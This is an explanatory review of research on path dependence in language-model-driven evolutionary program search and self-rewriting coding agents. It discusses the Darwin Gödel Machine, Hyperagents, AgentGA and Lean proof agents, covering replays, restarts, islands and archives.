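Researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs and asked a language model to identify numeric settings worth adjusting, such as step sizes and numbers of restarts. A standard tuning method then changed only those numbers, trying 24 combinations and using the results so far to choose the next one. This improved 22 of the 36 programs. The researchers compared 15 of the tuned programs with the final best program from the same run, and 13 matched or beat its score. One run worked on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible.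 The search ended with a score of 0.521, but tuning an intermediate program from that run raised the program's score to 0.886.

One of the program structures in that run could support a much better score with settings the search had failed to find, so the run was not locked in by structure. In most of the 15 cases, the structure came from the earlier part of the run, and a few evaluations spent on tuning could replace the improvement from later mutations. This suggests that the early choices worth worrying about are choices of structure. Nobody applied the same test to structures that the runs had rejected, so it is unknown whether any of those would have done better after tuning.

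The starting programs also influenced the final ones here. On the contest problems, they were already large, and the median best program ended at about the same length. On the mathematics tasks, the best programs grew by about a third and contained 70% more numbers than the starting programs. A language model sorted every edit into one or more of nine types. Changing numbers was the most common. Edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm were rarer, but their odds of raising the score were 1.55 times as high. The ratio for adding or removing an outside library was even higher, at 3.58, but it is based on 104 edits, and this was the one category where the model's labels matched a human's poorly.

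### Lines that come back

Pelleriti and colleagues noticed that models often restored code they had deleted. In one run on the Heilbronn problem, a program had a cooling rate of 0.99992, which controls how quickly its search stops accepting worse solutions. A mutation changed the rate to 0.99988, and four iterations later another mutation restored the original line. The same line disappeared and returned again over the next nine iterations. In the median run, about 30% of the lines that mutations added were lines the same lineage had lost earlier. These lines typically returned five iterations after they were deleted.

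The main text describes these lines as byte-identical, meaning the same down to the last character, but an appendix explains that the count also includes lines that returned with different numbers, and changes to comments or spacing. The share of exact repeats must therefore be lower than 30%, possibly much lower.

The share of returning lines also rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The searches may have become more repetitive, but some rise would occur even if the model's behaviour stayed the same, because deleted lines accumulate during a run and a new line has more chances of matching one.

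A line can return even if history doesn't constrain the run. If a model usually writes 0.99992 for a cooling rate, the line will return because of the model's training. The alternation between two versions resembles the two-program cycles in the grid experiment. Nobody has yet tested whether the returning lines would also appear in runs that had never contained them. If they did, the repetition would come from the model rather than from the run's history.

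The format in which the model writes its changes also affects the mutations. On one contest problem, when DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote edits to the parent program, 20% of its code changes reused lines it had earlier removed, changing only the numbers. When it wrote out the whole program, 2% did. An engineer can thus change which programs are neighbours without changing the model or the task.

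### Rerunning the breakthroughs

EvoTrace also stores the exact prompts, so Pelleriti and colleagues could replay decisive steps. They chose 36, most of which had produced a new best score, and sent each prompt to the model ten more times. In the median case, every reply was a program that ran and passed the evaluator's checks, but none was identical to the original. The median replay earned 76% of the original's score.

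Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the improvement is broadly reproducible even though the specific program is not. The 76% figure supports only part of this conclusion, because it compares a replay with the original program, whereas an improvement is a gain over the parent. If the parent scored 90 and the original child scored 100, a replay that scores 76 is worse than the parent. In one of their four illustrative cases, a problem about autocorrelation, the replays earned 96% of the original score, but the researchers describe the pattern as a return to the parent.

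Some drop is also predictable, because researchers choose which moment to replay after seeing that it produced a new best program. That program's score was partly luck, so further samples from the same prompt should do worse on average. The share of replays that beat the parent would be a fairer measure.

Given these results, chance probably decides which of many possible programs appears at a decisive step. They don't show whether this matters later, because each replay stopped after one mutation. Ferguson and Lalejini ran their replays to the original deadline to measure potentiation. If the 360 replays here had 50 iterations left on average, doing the same would take 18,000 iterations, about one and a half times as many as the whole dataset contains. A test that needs less computation could replay fewer moments, more times each.

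### Failed attempts in the prompt

In *PACEvolve*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) make the clearest claim that slow starts are hard to recover from. Their main test was to recover a formula for a vibrating system from data, with the error as the score. The basic version of their search added a summary of every attempt to the prompt. Searches that did not find a low-error formula early were very unlikely to find a better one later. Yan and colleagues suggest that the growing list of summaries leads the model to propose similar ideas, even after those ideas have failed.

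Three typical runs out of ten illustrate the pattern. To judge it, we need to know what would happen if earlier iterations had no influence on later ones. Suppose that each of 1,000 iterations has the same 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a good formula. Then about 39% of runs succeed, and of the runs that find nothing in the first 100 iterations, about 36% still succeed in the remaining 900. If far fewer slow starters recover than we would expect from this kind of calculation, the early failures are probably affecting later iterations, but if about as many recover, the early iterations were merely unlucky. Ten runs are too few to tell these cases apart reliably.

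Over ten repeats on the same problem, OpenEvolve's best run had an error about 1,200 times smaller than its worst. The runs of an older method that does not use a language model differed by a factor of only about two, although even the best of them was far worse than OpenEvolve's best. All of OpenEvolve's runs used the same data, model and number of iterations, so chance events within the runs must account for the spread. Whether those events came early or late remains untested.

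Yan and colleagues then added three remedies one at a time, running each version ten times. They first grouped the attempts by idea, summarized them, and removed ideas that kept failing. This improved the average and best results, but the worst runs still did poorly. They attribute this to the pruning, which removes weak ideas but never the best one so far. If that idea leads to a local optimum, it stays in the prompt and keeps influencing the search.

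The next remedy returned a stalled search to an earlier state. To detect stalling, the system measures what share of the remaining distance to the target each improvement covers:

R = (previous best − new best) / (previous best − target)

If the target is zero and the error falls from 0.4 to 0.3, R is 0.25, and R is zero when nothing improves. The system keeps a running average of R that gives more weight to recent iterations. When that average falls below a threshold, the system returns to an earlier point in the run, usually an early one, and removes everything after it from the prompt. This eliminated the poorest results but made the best ones slightly worse, apparently because the search spent less time refining good ideas. The third remedy, which let a stalled search borrow from a parallel one, reversed that decline and improved the average result.

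This comparison comes closer to showing path dependence than the plotted runs do, because the model, the task and the number of iterations stayed the same and returning to an earlier state changed how the bad runs ended. It doesn't separate the influence of the code from that of the prompt, since the system resets both. A version that kept the current program but cleared the prompt would test Yan and colleagues' explanation directly. On this task, restarts removed failures that pruning the notes did not.

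The same mechanism may operate inside a single agent's work. An agent here is a language model that runs commands, edits files and reads the results over many turns, rereading the conversation so far at each turn. *AGENTGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) describes how a small early difference could persist. If two agents receive the same task and one happens to open a different file first or try a different statistical method, each later decision takes that step into account, so the agents may end up working in quite different directions, each refining whatever it tried first. When the conversation becomes too long, the system summarizes older turns, but the summary keeps their conclusions.

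Tan and colleagues present this as a schematic explanation and did not measure it. In response, their system, AgentGA, gives each agent a short task and then starts a new agent with an empty conversation. The new agent can read the files that an earlier agent left behind, so it can change direction without losing the code. To test the explanation, researchers could start many agents from copies of one conversation, change a single early turn in half of them, and compare where the two groups end up.

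### Would fresh starts do as well?

All this affects the final result only if accumulated history contributes to it. Tan and colleagues tested this with AgentGA on 16 data-analysis competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions. AgentGA runs three lines in parallel for up to 20 rounds. In each round, an agent in each line usually starts with a copy of a parent's files and tries a few improvements. Its result replaces the line's current best only if it scores strictly higher. In a control version, every agent started from scratch, but each line still kept its best result. The researchers measured the average share of human teams that the final solution beat.

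| Version | Average share of teams beaten |
|---|---|
| AgentGA, with inherited files | 71.1% |
| Every agent from scratch, all 20 rounds | 67.3% |
| Every agent from scratch, AgentGA's stopping rule | 65.8% |
| One agent in a single long conversation | 61.2% |

With the same stopping rule, inheritance added about 5.4 points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 12.3), so the benefit is plausible but uncertain. Independent attempts, which inherited nothing, reached most of the full system's result. They also scored higher than AIDE, an earlier system that uses the same model to search over scripts. AIDE scored 57.6%, but with far less computation.

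The single long conversation is a flawed test of how early turns influence later ones. The researchers told each agent to make 180 attempts, but 14 of the 16 stopped early, after a median of 22.5. Because they ran fewer experiments, we can't tell from their lower score whether they had also become attached to an early idea.

Inheritance had a much stronger effect on the score that guided the search. Agents that inherited files beat the current best in their line 70.7% of the time, compared with 17.8% for agents that started from scratch in the same runs. The comparison favours inheritance, because an inheriting agent first reproduces its parent's best result and then needs only a small improvement. Still, as the best results improved, the success rate of agents starting from scratch fell from 37.5% in rounds 2 to 5 to zero in rounds 16 to 20. Agents with inherited files succeeded 66% of the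 time in those last rounds.

The accumulated improvements did not always help on a competition's own test data. Selection used a score on data that the researchers had set aside. In one competition, the winning lineage improved that score by 10% but went from beating 31.5% of teams to beating 26.0%. Tan and colleagues suggest this may have happened because the test data came from a later period than the training data, which the random split used for selection did not reflect. A lineage can therefore inherit adaptations to a flawed score as easily as useful code.

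An early lead among the three lines also predicted little. In 8 of the 14 runs that lasted at least ten rounds, the line that finished best was not leading at the midpoint. If the midpoint lead made no difference, this would happen in about nine runs. In 8 of all 16 runs, the final winner had ancestors in more than one line, so a lagging line could still contribute code.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) question more broadly whether the evolutionary part is necessary. Pelleriti and colleagues summarize the result as simple baselines matching elaborate evolutionary pipelines. If a baseline that draws programs independently does as well as an evolutionary search with the same budget, little of the final score can depend on which early programs survived, because independent draws have no survivors. AgentGA's control at least partly supports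 this view for the Kaggle tasks. So do the many cheap AlphaEvolve runs with which Georgiev and colleagues beat a published record, although each of those runs accumulated changes of its own.

Equal scores would leave several possibilities open. Both methods might reach the limit of what the model can write, in which case the model constrains them equally. A run's history might still affect which of several equally good programs it finds, which would be path dependence without lock-in. An evolutionary search could also match a baseline on average while some of its runs do much better and others get stuck, as the spread in PACEvolve's comparisons suggests. Pelleriti and colleagues add that evolutionary systems sometimes clearly beat independent sampling, but that the advantage depends heavily on the task, the starting program, the evaluator and the model.

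Whether independent sampling can match an evolving lineage probably depends partly on how many steps a solution requires. Suppose that a model makes any given helpful change in one attempt out of three, independently of the others. It would make six such changes at once in about 1 of 729 attempts, so a few thousand independent samples could match a lineage of six steps. For 15 changes, the chance falls to about 1 in 14 million. The calculation is crude, because a model that knows a finished algorithm can write all its parts together. But it suggests that simple baselines should do best on problems like most of those in EvoTrace, where the winning lineages had only four to six steps, and worst on problems that need as many steps as AlphaEvolve's 4 × 4 matrix multiplication did.

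## What do agents that rewrite their own code inherit?

In the searches described so far, the evolving program is separate from the mutation operator. AlphaEvolve may include a program that multiplies matrices well in its prompts, but that program doesn't write its own successor. An agent that rewrites its own code passes on both the code that solves the tasks and the code that will make the next change. An early edit can therefore affect later ones in two ways, by changing the program they start from and by changing how the agent's descendants edit it.

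Suppose two agents have the same score, but one produces a working child in half of its attempts and the other in a quarter. The first lineage needs about 12 attempts to accumulate six working changes and the second about 24, a constant twofold advantage. Improvement compounds only if each change makes the next one larger or more likely to succeed. The gap between the lineages then keeps widening, and early luck matters more than in an ordinary evolutionary search. Children also inherit the editing tool, so an edit that breaks it ends the lineage, however good the agent was.

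### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind for programming tasks. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests them instead. Each agent is Python code around a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only the code can change. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one that could only show or overwrite whole files.

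The run keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one. To choose a parent, the system gives every agent in the archive a weight that depends on its score α (the share of tasks it solves) and on n, the number of working children it already has:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks gets about ten times the weight in parent selection of one that solves 20%, if neither has children. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, the two are about equally likely to become parents. This method favors strong agents much less than a tournament of seven does, and it never rules out a weak agent completely. Only working children reduce an agent's weight, so an agent whose attempts all fail keeps its full weight and continues to use up attempts. A later system, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, instead chooses parents by the success of their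 descendants.

Next, OpenAI's o1 model usually reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer. The parent then carries out the request on a copy of its own code. The system tests the child on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it does well enough, and tests the strongest SWE-bench agents on 200 tasks in total. It discards children that don't run or can no longer edit code and adds all the others to the archive, even those that score worse than their parents.

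After 80 such attempts, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems in Python. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Three repeats on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so that result doesn't seem to be luck.

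Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent edits every descendant | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the latest working agent, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system needs both the archive and self-editing to keep improving. All versions ran for the same number of iterations, but a run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 each for the version with a fixed editor and the one without an archive. With twice the iterations, the cheaper versions might have caught up somewhat.

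### The route to the best agent

The system's improvements were ordinary programming aids. Agents gained the ability to view part of a file and to replace one passage instead of the whole file. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a language model choose the best one. Some agents became ancestors of a large share of the archive, notably the twenty-fourth, whose new features led to many variants.

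The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents, one at iteration 4 and one at iteration 56, that scored lower than their parents. Descendants of these two later outscored every earlier agent. A search that always edits the best agent would have abandoned both. Zhang and colleagues cite these dips as evidence for keeping an archive of weaker agents.

The dips fit that explanation, but they could also have other causes. The lower-scoring child may have contained something that later edits needed, like the mutation that destroyed NAND before EQU evolved in Avida. It may have carried a harmful change that later edits repaired. Or its score may have been low by chance, since the system tested each agent only once. To tell these possibilities apart, one could undo the edit in a descendant, as Lenski and colleagues did, or replay the run from the agents before and after the dip. If the cost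 is spread evenly over the iterations, 100 replays from iteration 56 would cost about $660,000.

The inherited code also contained adaptations to a particular language model. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored even higher, 59.5%, with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the first agent scored 19% with it. The Polyglot agents had solved their test tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of them scored 33.3%, barely above the first agent's 32.0%. Most of the gain on Polyglot therefore did not carry over, although Zhang and colleagues interpret both results as signs that the improvements transfer to other models.

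### Do better agents make better edits?

The Darwin Gödel Machine rests on the assumption that an agent that scores better at programming is also better at improving itself. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) tests this using the public logs of six runs: the full system, the version with a fixed editor and the version without an archive, each on both benchmarks.

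In the full SWE-bench run, the change in score from parent to child did not grow with the parent's score, as it would if better agents made better edits. When the parent scored 10 points higher, the change was 1.5 points lower on average, with a confidence interval from 3.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. The analysis measured the parent's quality and the change on different halves of the tasks, because otherwise parents with lucky scores would make their children look worse. The average effect of an edit also fell by 2.1 points every ten generations.

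The agents' editing skill may have improved despite these figures. A strong agent has fewer failures left to fix and more correct answers to break, so an equally skilled editor would gain less on it. In the SWE-bench run, a typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. Having a weak and a strong agent edit the same third agent would separate editing skill from the difficulty of improving a strong agent. The system also limits what a better parent can contribute, because the frozen o1 model decides what to change and the parent only carries it out.

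Self-editing made attempts more likely to produce a working agent. On SWE-bench, 49% succeeded when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the first agent edited every descendant.

| Share of SWE-bench attempts that produced a working agent | First half of the run | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Agents edit themselves | 43% | 55% |
| The first agent edits every descendant | 42% | 23% |

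The two versions began at nearly the same rate, as expected while the agents were still similar. As the agents diverged from the fixed editor, it became worse at modifying them, while the agents that edited themselves improved slightly. The gap was wider on Polyglot, at 75% against 23%. Rong He compares this to the evolution of mutational robustness in biology, where lineages come to tolerate changes better.

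An agent therefore inherits an editor that suits its code, which gives its lineage more working children per attempt. Since 43% of attempts already produce working children, even a perfect editor could raise their number by a factor of only about 2.3. The evidence supports this bounded benefit from self-editing and shows no sign that gains compound. But it comes from one system, with one pair of language models, over 80 iterations, so it can't rule out compounding in longer runs or in systems that can also change how they decide what to fix.

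### What selection alone could explain

The reanalysis also tested whether the failure shown to o1 influenced the edit. The system usually picked that failure at random from the parent's unsolved tasks, so an edit guided by it should have fixed it more often than the parent's other failures. Of the 145 edits that allowed the comparison, 12 fixed the chosen failure, while 16.4 would be expected to by chance. The prompt asked for general improvements, so an edit could be useful without favouring that failure. Early in the SWE-bench run, o1 proposed the same change, letting the editing tool change a range of lines, after seeing three different failures from two software projects and two parents. When a model suggests the same improvement from different starting points, losing one early lineage matters less, because another will probably receive the same suggestion.

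A single edit changed the score very little on average, by +1.1 points in the full SWE-bench run and −0.7 points with the fixed editor. Rong He used a simulation to test whether selection alone could still raise the best score. It gave every edit an expected effect of zero and used estimates from the logs for the spread of effects, the share of child agents that worked and the test noise. The best agent typically reached 51% in simulated full runs, compared with 50% in the real run. It typically reached 44% with a fixed editor, compared with 39% in reality, and 24% without an archive, compared with 23%. The simulation used numbers from the runs it reproduced, so it shows that selection could explain the results, but not that it did.

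In the version without an archive, each working child replaced its parent whether it scored higher or lower, so nothing selected for high scores. The 27-point gap between this version and the full system therefore reflects the effects of both the archive and selection. The version that always edits the best agent is a better test of the archive's contribution, because it selects strongly but never returns to a weaker agent. It finished about 10 points behind the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points behind on Polyglot.

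Even the SWE-bench gap may be due to chance, because the best agents in the simulated full runs mostly scored between 37% and 65%, a range that includes the greedy version's 39.7%. The Polyglot evidence is stronger, because the full system's three repeats scored within a few points of each other and well above the greedy version's 30%. Keeping an archive of weaker agents probably helps, but by much less than the comparison with no archive suggests.

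### Mistakes that survive their own revision

An agent that revises its own instructions may interpret its failures through the instructions that caused them. Rong He tested this in a controlled experiment that used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, as both the agent and the editor. The agent answered questions by following a short set of written instructions, and some sets contained deliberate errors. One rule told it to write counts in words, which reduced its accuracy on counting questions from 90% to zero because the expected answers were digits.

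The model made twelve revisions after failures that this rule had caused. It could see the correct answer each time, but none of the revisions fixed the problem. In six cases, the model concluded that the agent had not followed the rule, although the agent had written "five" as instructed. Two revisions stated the rule more firmly. The editing prompt had asked the model to keep rules about answer format, but when a follow-up experiment allowed changes to them, only 1 of 11 revisions fixed the problem. A planted rule to round arithmetic results was easier to undo. Five of the six revisions that followed a failure caused by that rule undid it.

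One result of the experiment also resembles entrenchment. When the instructions contained no errors, the revisions fixed the question shown about half the time but lowered the overall score by 19 points on average. One line in the original instructions controlled the length and format of answers. Scores fell 4.9 points when revisions kept that line and 26 points when they rewrote it. In a second study, the researcher put the line where the editor couldn't change it. The average loss with the same model fell to a point or less, although the studies also differed in other ways.

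### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on agents that get better at coding tasks also getting better at rewriting their own code. Coding skill may carry over in this way, but skill at writing poetry probably doesn't. The system also keeps fixed the step that decides what to change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, combines the agent that solves tasks and the agent that proposes and makes changes into one program that can edit any part of itself. The main experiments still kept the language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents fixed.

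On Polyglot, the new system improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers also tested it on predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and on writing reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated robot. They ran each version five times for 100 iterations, and the table gives the median score of the best agent on tasks held back from the search.

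| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Editable improvement procedure | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Fixed improvement procedure | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Part of the early progress came from learning the format, and the zeros in the table are partly due to versions that rarely followed it. The difference between the new system and the hand-adapted one was not statistically significant on either task.

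In the robot task, agents spent the search writing rewards that taught a robot to walk. In the final test, they had to write a reward that taught it to raise its body as high as possible. The hand-adapted system's rewards often led to a local optimum in which the robot stood tall, while the new system's rewards almost always taught it to jump.

The agents also added features to the improvement procedure that nobody had specifically requested, such as a log of scores across generations and a file of notes. In one note, an agent wrote that generation 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers but rejected too many, and proposed combining its strictness with generation 64's balance. Descendants can build on such findings instead of rediscovering them, but they may also inherit mistaken conclusions, much as Yan and colleagues suspected that a list of old attempts kept their searches near failed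 ideas. The experiments did not test whether a wrong note can hold a lineage back.

### Does a learned procedure transfer?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the system had learned a general method of improvement by moving evolved agents to the unseen task of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the improvement procedure, let it generate new task-solving agents for 50 iterations, and measured how much the best one gained over its starting point.

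| What the run started with | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved procedure and evolved task agent | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |
| Evolved procedure only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Evolved task agent only | 0.100 | 0.000 to 0.560 |
| Neither | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.130 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the evolved procedure. This comparison is close to the experiment missing from the Darwin Gödel Machine logs, because different editors work on the same starting agent. The agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing on the new task, so whatever they had learned was specific to the old tasks.

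The size of the gain is harder to interpret because the starting agents again scored zero for answering in the wrong format. An evolved procedure that quickly fixes the format would raise the score from zero to whatever the language model can already achieve, so the test may partly measure skill at setting up a new task. Giving every version a working output format from the start would separate this skill from the ability to improve a decent grader.

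A longer test allowed the improvement procedure to keep changing. After 200 iterations, runs that began with an evolved agent reached a median of 0.640, and runs that began with the original agent reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. On this evidence, starting without the evolved procedure slowed the search, but the gap had mostly closed by iteration 200. Zhang and colleagues present the result as a sign that improvements can accumulate across runs, but say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

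### Proof agents that kept dropping the same idea

Selection can also remove a promising approach before it has become useful. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in agents that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. The agents could rewrite their prompts, tools and working methods, while a fixed program outside their control checked each proof. An agent received credit for a theorem only if the complete proof passed.

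The starting agent tried each proof once and never corrected it. It solved 12.7% of 244 held-out problems, which were not used for selection. The best agent after 15 generations solved 45.1%. Much of that improvement came by generation 2, when one agent solved 38.9%. But another agent, which did best in its generation on the training tasks, solved only 11.9% of the held-out problems, fewer than the starting agent.

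The successful agents used a small repair loop. They wrote a whole proof, ran Lean, fed the error message back to the language model and tried again a limited number of times. They also added tools to check that cited theorems existed, because the model often invented names. Larger repair loops did worse, partly because long prompts led to timeouts. One agent that allowed 20 to 25 attempts per problem solved only 3 of its 76 training tasks.

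The alternative is decomposition, in which the agent breaks a theorem into smaller lemmas, proves each one and assembles them. Three main branches tried it:

- The first branch added a tool for looking up lemmas, but the fixed program blocked the tool and nearly every task crashed. A descendant without the tool solved only 13% of its tasks.
- Agents in the second branch stated self-contained lemmas that Lean could check separately. One of them produced 173 verified lemmas, along with 958 that were only labels, but it did little to combine them into the final proof. A later agent still carried inherited decomposition code that ran on none of its 76 tasks.
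- The third branch eventually planned lemmas, proved them and tried to assemble the theorem. It used this method only after repair had failed, so it faced only the hardest problems, and the lemmas often didn't fit the theorem they were meant to support.

The pass/fail reward explains much of this. An agent that proved nine of the ten lemmas it needed received the same credit as one that proved none, and its extra steps used up its time limit. In Avida, the populations rewarded only for EQU lost the code for simpler functions in the same way.

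Some decomposition steps were never tested by selection because the agents left them out of their own code. One strong early agent wrote the exact fix needed to check lemmas separately, but improved its tools instead of using it. Another postponed the step as "too risky". In a self-rewriting system, the current agent decides which mutations to attempt, so its habits can narrow the search before any mutation is tested.

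The pruning was incomplete. At least four agents that used decomposition were the best of their generations, and each could have influenced later ones. The idea was also never lost for good, because the language model kept proposing it, whereas in Avida random mutation has to rebuild a lost function piece by piece. But the accumulated work that might have made decomposition reliable did not survive.

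Li and colleagues cite another system, Goedel-Architect, which solves 99.2% of the same kind of held-out problems. Its human designers built decomposition into it. It uses a different language model, so its success doesn't show that these agents could have reached the same method within 15 generations. Li and colleagues ran the evolving benchmark only once, so it's unclear whether other runs would have kept decomposition. They suggest rewarding verified decomposition directly. Restarting several runs from one saved archive, and giving half of them credit for each verified lemma, would show whether the original reward held the agents back.

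## Can archives, separate populations and restarts undo an early choice?

Li and colleagues' proof agents lost their decomposition code because it gave no benefit while it was unfinished. Researchers in evolutionary computation have long had remedies for this kind of loss. Some keep alternatives alive while one candidate takes over, and others restart the search. A remedy helps only if it addresses what is holding the run back, which may be a missing lineage, a gap in the fitness landscape, a language model that keeps writing the same program, or a limit that every run shares.

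### Islands and archives

An island is a subpopulation that evolves mostly apart from the others, so a takeover on one island doesn't spread to the rest. In the earlier example with three optional changes, the cache took over first in 64% of runs under proportionate selection but led to no further improvements, while the new data layout led to the best program. Five separate islands would all adopt the cache only 11% of the time (0.64⁵), and at least one would adopt the new layout the other 89% of the time. This works only because chance leads the islands to different choices. A greedy search would choose the cache on every island. The islands also share one budget, so each of the five gets a fifth of the evaluations.

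Most systems let islands occasionally exchange their best programs. This spreads useful discoveries, but it also lets a takeover on one island spread to others. If one cached program reaches the island with the new layout, it has about a 16% chance of establishing itself there, by Haldane's equation. If it does, the layout is likely to disappear unless the faster algorithm arrives first.

Resets carry a similar risk. FunSearch, Google DeepMind's 2023 forerunner of AlphaEvolve, regularly emptied the half of its islands with the lowest best scores and restarted each from the best program of a surviving island. This frees computation from islands stuck at poor results. But with ten islands, the three or four where the new layout scores 1.1 would usually be among the five emptied. Resets, like selection, depend on current scores, and the replacement programs descend from the current winners.

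An archive can protect a weaker program without isolating it. In MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, the user chooses features that describe a candidate, such as its length, and the search keeps the best candidate for each combination of feature values. A weaker program therefore survives only if it differs from every stronger one in at least one of those features. If one feature is the data layout, the archive keeps the cached program as the best with the old layout and the 1.1-point program as the best with the new one. If the only feature is length and the two programs are equally long, the cached program replaces the other.

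Storing a program in an archive doesn't ensure that it will have descendants. If a run draws parents evenly from 100 stored programs, each gets about one mutation per 100 iterations, so a 100-iteration run hardly develops any of them. If the run favours high-scoring parents, lower-scoring alternatives may never be selected.

*Lineage-Aware Search Control for LLM-Based Evolutionary Factor Mining* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes LineageEvo, a system that evolves formulas for predicting stock returns. It picks a lineage first and then a parent within it. A lineage's chance of selection depends partly on its best score and partly on 1/(n + 1), where n is its current number of members. If one lineage has nine members and another has one, their best scores are equal, and the two parts have equal weight, the small lineage supplies the parent 67% of the time, compared with 10% if the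 search drew one of the ten formulas at random.

This method raised the entropy of the lineages, which measures how evenly the population divides among them, from 0.405 to 2.154. If the figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to about 1.5 and 8.6 equally large lineages. LineageEvo also found formulas that predicted returns better than those of eight rival methods, but it gave the language model notes on each lineage's past too, so the better predictions can't be credited to the even division alone.

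### Novelty, weaker selection and new arrivals

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, ignores the score and selects candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. A run can then reach better designs by passing through low-scoring ones that selection by score would eliminate. But most new behaviors are useless, and someone has to define which differences count.

ShinkaEvolve, one of the four systems in the EvoTrace dataset, uses a milder version, discarding some proposed programs that closely resemble existing ones before evaluating them. This saves evaluations but not model calls, and it can't make a model propose more original programs. In Gurkan and colleagues' experiment, some chains kept the same structure through all 300 mutations, so a filter against repeated structures would have rejected every mutation in those chains.

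*TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reduces repetition earlier by asking the model for several distinct programs in one reply. When recent replies have changed nothing in an island's archive, the system requests more programs per reply, up to seven. On a circle-packing task, the first program in a seven-program reply improved on its parent in 9.1% of replies, and at least one of the seven did so in 32.7%. If all seven had independent 9.1% chances, at least one would improve in 49% of replies, so the later programs must improve less often than the first or tend to fail when it does.

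Writing the programs together still helped on another mathematical task. Yang and colleagues compared joint replies with separate requests that used the same prompt, and let each version evaluate about 800 programs. The joint replies averaged 0.331 and the separate requests 0.347, where lower is better.

Weaker selection lets temporarily inferior candidates survive longer. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) applied weaker selection to a search whose early choices cannot be undone. They began with a prompt that contained worked examples, and each mutation deleted one to four tokens (words or pieces of words). No mutation could put a token back, so a lineage could never recover a useful token it had lost. When they instead deleted tokens greedily, one at a time in random order, the accuracy of the final prompt varied noticeably with the order.

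Wang and colleagues' evolutionary version used slightly weaker tournaments and let only new offspring compete for places in the population. A parent couldn't keep its place because of an old score, and its line continued only if its offspring did well. With four worked examples in the prompt, this search averaged 81.3% over six classification tasks, compared with 77.3% for a simpler method that deleted tokens from left to right and tolerated small losses. Wang and colleagues report that the offspring rule balanced speed and quality better than many complex methods of preserving diversity, and reduced the early convergence that a standard genetic algorithm struggled to overcome. In preliminary tests, novelty search gave no significant advantage. They add that the offspring rule sacrifices some exploration, so it may do less well elsewhere.

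Even so, the search depended on its starting template, because it could only delete tokens and so couldn't turn one template into another. Wang and colleagues repeated it from three templates that differed only in details such as separators and minor wording. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the average accuracy of the evolved prompts ranged from 60.8% to 75.1% across the templates.

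Once every candidate descends from one ancestor, code that the ancestor lacked can come only from mutation or from new programs created independently. Such programs start with low scores, though. In AgentGA, agents that started from scratch beat the best result in their line less and less often, and never in the last five rounds. New programs therefore need protection, for example by competing only with candidates of similar age. The later they arrive, the more evaluations they need to catch up.

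Recombination can join changes from two lines only if both lines are still present. Combining the new layout with the faster algorithm gives the best program, which scores 1.6. Combining the layout with the cache gives a program that scores only 1.0, worse than either parent. If every program has the cache and no other change, recombination just produces more programs with the cache.

### The arithmetic of restarts

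Restarting removes every inherited obstacle, along with all the useful work. If a run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The number of runs needed for a 90% chance is therefore

n = ln 0.1 / ln(1 − p)

Three of Ferguson and Lalejini's 1,000 runs found a solution. At that 0.3% success rate, the formula gives 767 runs. But three successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.06% to 0.9%, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from about 260 to 3,700.

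When replayed from generation 39, Population A succeeded 40% of the time, so five replays would probably include a success. But the researchers learned this only by replaying a run they already knew had succeeded. Someone still searching would have had 1,000 populations and no way to tell which were promising. Replaying each one five times from generation 39 would take 5,000 runs of 161 generations, about five times the computation of 767 complete restarts.

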